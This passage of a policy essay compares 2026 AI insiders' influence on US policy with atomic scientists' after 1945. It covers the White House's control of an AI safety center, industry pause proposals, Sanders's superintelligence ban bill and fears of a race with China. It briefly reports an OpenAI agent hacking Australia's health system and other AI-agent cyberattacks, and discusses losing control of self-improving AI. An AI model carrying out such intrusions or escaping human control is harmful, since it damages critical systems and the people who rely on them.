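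On November 8, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The article relied on two former officials who wanted to protect the people still working at the center. By then the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, because the man who took over in April had resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

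Critics feared political appointees would change or suppress findings to please the industry. One of them, Caroline Siegel Singh, works for the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded in 1945. She wanted nonpartisan experts to make such policy. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and attention. That is possible, since the center had little of either under the Commerce Department. But it had stopped publishing, so outsiders could no longer check whether its judgments were changing.

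OpenAI had asked the government to give the center more money and support, and in August Congress had asked why the reports had stopped. Neither seems to have had much effect by November. The industry's access therefore did not guarantee success, at least when officials were competing for control of the same work.

The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his scientific advisory council for a report on the risks. In October he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and of coordinating efforts to keep the United States ahead. The report gives scientists a formal way to advise the president, but a body meant to preserve American leadership is unlikely to start by recommending a slowdown.

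### Wang's warning in November

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long warning on November 22. A few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had claimed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Common Dreams reported that other mathematicians had not yet verified the proof.

Wang accepted it and concluded that AI would soon be able to do AI research, which he argued takes much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, wrote that many physicists would regard inventing the atomic bomb as homework compared with the hypothesis (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). The practical obstacles that remained, in his view, were knowledge of particular fields, technical connections to other systems, and experiments.

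The argument depends on how much those obstacles matter. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, but an AI researcher has to train models to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and many chips. The bomb is an awkward comparison for Wang because the Manhattan Project shows that the practical part can be most of the work, even if the physics was homework. But the project also shows that a determined organization can finish that part in a few years.

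Wang doubted that people could keep control of AI that improved itself without limits. He called the industry's assumption that superintelligence was inevitable "lazy" and wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path" but did not say what it should do instead.

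Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to require it. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China. In a second post, Wang cited Meta's support for the accord and its months-long delay of its Muse model. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called on all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI with AI. That would be a real limit if someone measured and enforced it, but it is also what Meta ordinarily does.

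The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the danger came from the people who controlled the technology. Her objection matters for policy because a limit on capability would do little to stop governments or companies from misusing the systems they already have.

Hinton had recently warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that the matter "can't wait until 2027." She asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

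### Two proposals from the companies

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model and outlined a proposed federal law. He listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. California's SB 53 already includes some risk assessment requirements, so a federal law could build on the state's experience. The last two principles are harder for a state to regulate, because a developer could do the same research elsewhere.

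That day Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Phillips, *Call Me A Radical*, 2026). They wanted developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability.

Within four months, a request to "support an international effort" had become two fairly concrete proposals, both from companies whose senior scientists had signed the July letter. The nuclear physicists of 1945 had seen a loose idea develop into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report just as quickly. But other companies immediately attacked Amodei's speed limit. On December 1, Jeff Bezos presented Ergo, a new Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters, whose weights anybody could download and alter. Amazon had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023 but was not among the six companies that signed the September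 accord.

### Sanders and the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 23. Sanders had announced within days of Coxon's resignation that the bill was coming. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. It would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

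A bill that creates a federal department may have been in preparation before Coxon wrote anything. The insiders' part in Sanders's later campaign is easier to document. On December 2, arguing for a law, he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and named the experts he was relying on. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he quoted Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the reply to Coxon that Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had posted on X in September. He also quoted Amodei and Musk.

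But Sanders was using the insiders' words to support a policy many of them had not asked for. The July signers asked for the ability to slow down, and Amodei had written two days earlier that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Passing Sanders's bill would therefore not be a success for Amodei, though it might be for Coxon or Hubinger, depending on what they wanted the government to do.

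Retellings also exaggerated the companies' restraint. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, but the company had only postponed training one model.

Sanders cited recent events as well as experts. He told the Senate that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's health care system, as the country's prime minister had revealed in September, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also listed disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a failure of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency (Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). The hacking case directly supports his argument about AI agents, but the disruptions support it only if AI caused them, which is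 much less clear.

Finally, Sanders said that 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities, that 81 percent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, and that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data center construction. The local votes were binding, which makes them better evidence than poll responses. But a person can oppose a data center because of its noise, land use or electricity demand without having heard of recursive self-improvement. The 1968 protests against missile sites near Chicago were ambiguous in the same way.

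After the November elections, Sanders urged what he called a "new Democratic majority" to pass a ban. He plans to reintroduce his bill when the next Congress meets in January 2027. Its members will also have to decide on Gallego's special committee, which most of Solender's sources thought had a decent chance. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was still undecided in September. Trump could veto any bill to slow AI that both chambers passed.

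### Tracing each response to its causes

The four tests of influence give different results for each response. The table covers access, decisions and law, along with the likeliest main cause.

| Response | Insiders' access | Effect on the decision | Binding law | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2 | Not clear before the order, good afterwards | None from the July letter, which came later | An order to agencies, voluntary for companies | The hacking ability of new models |
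| Channel with China, September 25 | No visible link to the letter | Possible but undocumented | No | Diplomacy between the two governments |
| Accord, September 29 | Company heads signed it | Probably helped bring in outside evaluators, but no pacing | No | The Hugging Face attack |
| Control of the testing center, April to November | OpenAI lobbied for the center | Little or none | No | Rivalry among officials and concern about security |
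| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 23 | Sanders quoted insiders by name | Helped him make his case | Not passed | Insiders' warnings, incidents and voters' hostility to AI |

Incidents explain more of the federal response than warnings do. The administration became interested in testing models once they could carry out cyberattacks, and the accord's ban on intrusions followed actual intrusions. Some insiders were responding to the same events, so their influence is hard to separate from that of the attack. Amodei had the attack in mind when he asked for evaluators, and both the attack and his request may have contributed to the accord's use of outside auditors.

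Insiders did have some effect of their own on what people talked about and what companies promised. No new accident happened in the second week of September, so dozens of legislators would probably not have demanded action that week without Coxon's post. On the day it appeared, Amodei's essay led Altman to promise evaluators the same access.

Public opinion is the hardest test to apply. Sanders's polling figures measure opinion at one moment, so they cannot show whether the July letter or Coxon's resignation changed anyone's mind. Voters were also hearing about jobs, electricity, children and cyberattacks. To isolate the insiders' effect, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after a warning, in a week without a major incident, which was rare in 2026.

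## What the atomic scientists' experience predicts for AI researchers

By December 2026, AI insiders had won attention and some promises from their companies, but no federal law to slow their field. Nuclear physicists tried to influence their government for much longer, and their record suggests three hypotheses about experts:

- They lose influence once the state has the working technology.
- Governments listen to them when they offer a capability and ignore them when they urge restraint.
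- They regain influence when harm becomes visible and the public organizes.

A useful hypothesis should fit the AI history as well as the nuclear one, although the AI history is short and unfinished.

### State control came before the bomb

The physicists had, if anything, more influence after the first test in July 1945 than before it, which is evidence against the hypothesis that possession of the bomb reduced their influence. Bohr, the Franck committee and Szilard all failed to change policy before Hiroshima. Within a year of the bombing, scientists had helped defeat the War Department's bill and drafted the basis of American policy on international control. Their defeats in 1950 and 1954 fit the hypothesis better, but the agreements of 1963 and 1972 do not.

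Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in 1944, later wrote that one state had "usurped" the nuclear age "even before birth," in a passage that Common Dreams quotes. The timing he describes suggests that whether scientists could campaign depended more on who controlled the work and public discussion of it than on whether the weapon existed. The Army took over fission research in 1942, when nobody had a bomb, and decided who could discuss the work. Scientists could campaign only after Hiroshima had lifted part of the secrecy.

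No government has taken over a frontier AI laboratory, so the hypothesis is untested for AI. American officials still depend on the companies for much of what they know about new models. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, a 2026 opinion column, argues that the government understood the science of the bomb, but that no senior official has shown a full or timely grasp of the work in AI laboratories. The column overstates what officials understood in the 1940s, since Truman believed Groves's prediction of a 20-year monopoly. Officials who depend on AI insiders have a reason to listen to them, but they hear mostly what the heads of the companies choose to tell them.

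### Offers of capability and requests for restraint

The nuclear record up to 1954 mostly supports the second hypothesis. Bohr, the Franck committee, the petitioners and Oppenheimer's advisory committee all urged restraint and failed, while Teller and Lawrence pressed for a more powerful bomb and got a program to build one. But offering a weapon was not enough by itself, since the 1939 letter to Roosevelt led to little until British scientists made a stronger case two years later.

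Governments also sometimes accepted restraint. In 1963 the superpowers gave up nuclear tests in the air but kept testing underground, and in 1972 they limited missile defenses that many experts thought would not work. Officials seem to accept restraint more readily when they have to give up little that they want. Advice that matches what a government already wants can also look more influential than it is. Truman was worried about a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he might have approved an American one without Teller's advice.

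AI executives have made both kinds of argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have each argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The paper also reports that OpenAI opposed rules on copyrighted material by warning that they would hurt the United States in a race with China.

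Official language was similar. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons recalls that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The Biden administration may have differed less than its public statements suggested. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an Axios report that, in private, Biden's senior officials always came back to beating China.

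When insiders asked for the means to slow AI in 2026, the White House responded with an accord that did not limit the speed of AI development. This fits the hypothesis, but a request framed as a way to stay ahead can also fail. Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls.

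### Visible harm and an organized public

Fallout and missile sites near American cities both support the third hypothesis. Hiroshima is a harder test because no harm from a new technology had ever been more visible, and the public was eager to hear from scientists. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* reports that *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer and others, became a bestseller and then a short film. The scientists got civilian control at home, but not the international control they had called for in the book.

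Congress could establish civilian control of atomic energy on its own, but international control needed Stalin's agreement. So public pressure helped mainly with what the scientists' own government could do alone. By the same reasoning, American voters could get compulsory audits of AI companies more easily than a joint slowdown with China.

Timing also mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a temporary period, from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. The bomb's effect on the public and a sense of international crisis made this possible.

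AI has caused visible trouble, but nothing comparable to Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that it had not caused mass deaths, and described nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of two cities. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 damaged computer systems, which engineers could repair. Even so, the attacks helped produce the accord, and residents have organized successfully against data centers. The hypothesis would gain support if another incident led Congress to set binding limits, and lose support if the law stayed the same after a grave incident and sustained protest.

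### The conditions compared

| Condition | Atomic scientists | AI researchers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the laboratories | The US government, from 1942 | Competing private companies |
| Who can speak publicly | Nobody on the project before August 1945; afterward anyone, within secrecy rules | Current and former staff, within confidentiality agreements |
| How replaceable the experts are | Scarce in 1939; few were indispensable by 1945 | Scarce and highly paid, but AI agents do more of the work |
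| How united they are | Broadly agreed on what a bomb would do, but divided over policy | Divided over the danger as well as the policy |
| Their financial stake | Mostly salaries from public money | High pay and shares in the companies |
| Rival state | Germany, whose program had stalled; later the Soviet Union, which was building a bomb | China, which is close behind but whose aims are disputed |
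| Choke points | Uranium and the plants that processed it; journal editors in 1940 | Advanced chips; model weights until someone releases them |

AI researchers' clearest advantage over the atomic scientists is their freedom to speak. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quoted several insiders by name. Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, gave about 50 percent. A Met Lab scientist who published a comparable estimate in July 1945 would have broken wartime security rules.

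Private ownership also helps, because a company depends on staff who can join a competitor. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield attributed AI activists' successes partly to the shortage of people with their skills. He quoted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as saying that "there aren't enough researchers to go around." In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed the protest letter against Project Maven. That year, 50 researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

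Belfield defined bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it refuses to agree, and to withstand the losses from refusing oneself. He expected AI workers to keep some of this power as long as companies relied on highly skilled people. But he warned that universities were training many more of them, and that nondisclosure agreements could stop employees from speaking out even after they left.

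He did not discuss whether AI itself might replace researchers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. If each researcher also worked one day, people supplied 1 of every 6.7 workdays, or about 15 percent. Their share of the value may have been higher, since an agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's and people still directed the work. But a strike disrupts a company less if agents can continue part of the research.

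Automation could also leave fewer people able to give a warning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies might employ fewer researchers, and that those who remained might lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. It adds that a handful of people might then decide whether to develop dangerous abilities, with few checks on them. The physicists never faced this risk, because reactors could not do the work of designing new reactors.

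Disagreement about the danger also puts AI researchers at a disadvantage. Before the first nuclear test, a few physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues dismissed the fear after checking calculations. The Mint column reports that opponents of AI regulation cite this as an exotic fear that came to nothing, but AI researchers have no accepted calculation that would settle their own fears. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. That is a fair objection to treating Hubinger's and Irving's figures as measurements, but it does not justify ignoring what employees have seen of their own models and safeguards.

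AI researchers' financial interests make their warnings easier to dismiss. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column, notes that the main figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, not scientists, soldiers or officials. Their calls to limit the pace of AI revived the suspicion that such warnings serve the companies' own interests. Junior staff can answer that suspicion by giving up money, as Coxon did, but for most this would be a financial sacrifice that Szilard never faced.

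Restricting chips is the best way to limit AI training, but researchers do not control chips and can directly withhold only their own work. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's computing power for advanced AI. Those two governments could use chips to limit training.

### How a government could shut the researchers out

The case for pessimism is that a government that comes to regard AI as vital to national security can repeat what it did with the bomb. It can classify the research, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for a whole field, hire experts who agree with it, as it did for the hydrogen bomb, or take control of the laboratories, as the Army did in 1942. The US government has already ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, so it can restrict a company's work without owning the company. Researchers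 who objected could lose their audience and later be denied access to the research.

The weak premise in this argument is that state control permanently ends experts' influence. After three years of Army control, scientists helped defeat the Army's bill, and Linus Pauling later campaigned against nuclear tests from outside the government. A government that took over an AI laboratory would also need willing staff. In 1942 the physicists mostly supported the project because they feared Hitler, but many AI employees might not want to work for a government that had seized their laboratory. Employees would have less leverage as AI agents did more of the work.

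Optimists can point out that private companies still hold the most advanced AI systems. Their employees can resign and explain why, and voters can elect a Congress that wants stricter rules. In July 1945, the public did not know about the atomic bomb and so could not vote on it.

But this argument assumes that the people who control the systems want what the worried researchers want. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president's order could kill people within the hour, whereas an AI model would do harm later, through the people who misuse it. Still, the head of a company can decide alone to release a model that may affect millions. If he disagrees with his staff, the company's independence from the government does not help the staff.

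A public resignation may persuade legislators, but it can also weaken the dissenters who stay. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers want to slow down and 15 of them leave, the share who want to slow down falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent (15 of 85), before the company hires anyone new.

### Racing a rival that is not racing

The German bomb program that the refugee physicists feared had stalled. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarizes the historian Mark Walker's explanation that Nazi officials and German scientists did not believe they could develop nuclear weapons in time for the war. Historians generally think the transcripts of secretly recorded conversations between captured German scientists confirm his account. The German leadership decided in 1942 against a large program, more than two years before American intelligence was sure of it.

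Belfield uses this history to argue that well-meaning experts can speed up a dangerous technology by racing a rival that is not racing them. He suggests that the wartime project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as a decade, though that figure is speculative because nobody knows what the United States would have done after the war without the project. His other main example is the "missile gap." In the late 1950s American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By a new estimate in 1961, the Soviet Union had only four, against about 40 American ones.

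Racing can be a reasonable gamble even if the fear behind it turns out to be wrong. It makes sense if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that a rival is racing, *B* is the harm a country would avoid by beating it, and *C* is the harm that racing itself would add. If *B* is ten times *C*, any chance above 10 percent is enough. In 1939 Szilard had good reason to think the chance was higher than that, since scientists in Berlin had discovered fission and he could not see what they were doing with it.

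By the end of 1944 *p*, the probability that Germany would build a bomb, was close to zero, yet Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the project. They could still argue that the bomb might shorten the war with Japan, but that was a different reason for building it. Their failure to reconsider is therefore harder to defend than their original mistake.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think that *C* is unusually large for AI. Developing AGI is easier and faster without regard for safety, so whoever takes the most risks has an advantage in a race. The winner might then lose control of its system. They also argue that *p* is not fixed, because China could decide to race in response to the United States racing.

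They find little sign that China is already racing to build superintelligence. Its government does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing, and neither side has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in policies that help them compete. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further and argues that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

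Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to superintelligence. The same study cites a plan by the Bank of China to invest a trillion yuan, and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. Both could be efforts to protect a valuable industry, but they should still make an observer less confident that China is not racing.

China may also be close behind the United States without racing. If China is not racing, the case for an American crash program is weaker. But if the American lead is as short as Amodei estimates, China could still overtake the United States during a long unilateral American pause.

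Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead so it could use part of it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack first to prevent American dominance, and that the US government would choose to use its lead that way. Ord gives another reason for doubt. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, he concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close and leave little time for safety work at the end.

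### Signs of a misjudged race

Four kinds of evidence would help show whether China is racing:

- **Publication.** Leading Chinese researchers might suddenly stop publishing, as American fission physicists did in 1940. A steady flow of papers and downloadable models would suggest the opposite, though a secret project could exist beside it.
- **Computing power.** China's government might move large numbers of advanced chips into one guarded project instead of leaving them with many companies.
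- **Spending.** At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American economic output in a year. A single state AI program on that scale would be hard to hide.
- **Capability.** Independent tests can show whether Chinese models are catching up faster than their past rate of progress would predict.

The last test needs a forecast made in advance because of past errors. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell. Later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating earlier trends could have predicted the model's performance.

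But an intelligence estimate can also understate a rival's progress, as Groves's did for the Soviet bomb. An analyst should therefore decide beforehand what evidence would raise or lower the estimate. Someone outside the race must also be able to check the estimate. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, which helped the myth of the missile gap survive. An AI researcher who joined a secret national project would have the same problem, because the evidence that justified the race might come only from the people running it.

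### Disputes over the nuclear analogy

Writers disagree about what the nuclear history shows. In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner (2026) writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the start but felt powerless to impose limits, and he hears similar alarm from AI engineers today. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

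Both are partly right, because the physicists had much more power to help start the project than to stop it. But Posner overstates how widespread their concern was at Los Alamos and repeats the doubtful popular view that the Einstein letter launched the project.

AI developers have found reassurance in the same history. The Atlantic's *The Man Who Wrote the AI Doomer Bible* (2023) reports that Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* became popular among them. Rhodes once wrote that the discovery of fission, and therefore the bomb, was inevitable: "To stop it, you would have had to stop physics." *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) likewise concludes from the book that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it.

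Nobody could have prevented the discovery of fission for long, but a discovery does not determine when a government will pay to turn it into a weapon. Germany had excellent physicists and was fighting a desperate war, yet it did not build a bomb. Its example gives little support to the claim that every capable country must build whatever it can.

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds them useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. She also wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The employees who signed the July letter also wanted the option to gain time, so a reader can reject the analogy and still accept much of their request.

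In their 2024 essay, Klyman and Piliero raise an objection that bears more directly on scientists' influence. A nuclear power station can run without the steps that make bomb material, so an expert can ask for a ban on those steps. With AI, the same system may help one user design a drug and another design a nerve agent. This makes it harder for AI researchers to make the kind of specific request that every successful nuclear campaign made.

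Governments could agree to limit what they do with AI, along the lines of the agreement on naval incidents between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers without limiting the number of ships, and required each side to warn the other of some maneuvers in advance. Governments could similarly notify each other of AI incidents or large training runs. The channel that Washington announced with China in September 2026 resembles an arrangement for reporting incidents.

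*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, defends a more modest use of the nuclear record. It argues that the record can supply concepts, expose mistakes and make bold proposals easier to discuss without being a model to copy. The review also acknowledges that researchers are reasoning from a single case and cannot test what would have happened otherwise.

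### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1974, researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter asking colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Their colleagues largely complied. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* calls the letter the first of its kind in the history of science and compares it with the AI pause letter of 2023.

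Most laboratories kept to the pause. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The next year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. AI researchers also met at Asilomar in 2017 and wrote a set of principles, which several thousand researchers later signed, but the principles did not stop any experiments.

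The DNA case counts against two of the hypotheses. Biologists urged restraint and a government agency acted on their advice, although nobody had yet been visibly harmed. But conditions were more favorable than for physicists in 1939 or AI companies today. The letter named particular kinds of experiment and asked for a temporary halt. Much of the research depended on public grants, so an agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. Few companies were selling products that a pause would delay. Even so, the pause could not bind secret military laboratories, and the Soviet Union was running a large biological weapons program in the same decade.

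The letter's effect on the public was harder to control. The Genetic Literacy Project writes that in both 1974 and 2023, researchers' fairly specific concern soon came to stand for much wider political, social and even spiritual worries. Such worries can bring in allies, as fear of an accident did near the proposed missile sites in Chicago, but they can also move the debate beyond scientists' expertise.

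The estimated chance that voluntary restraint will succeed depends largely on which past cases are counted. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* past cases. If the only case is the physicists' failed agreement of 1939, the estimate is 1/3. Adding the biologists' successful pause of 1974 raises it to 1/2, and adding the failed AI pause of 2023 lowers it to 2/5. The rule treats the cases as equally relevant, but they are not, because an AI company with shareholders differs from a university biology laboratory.
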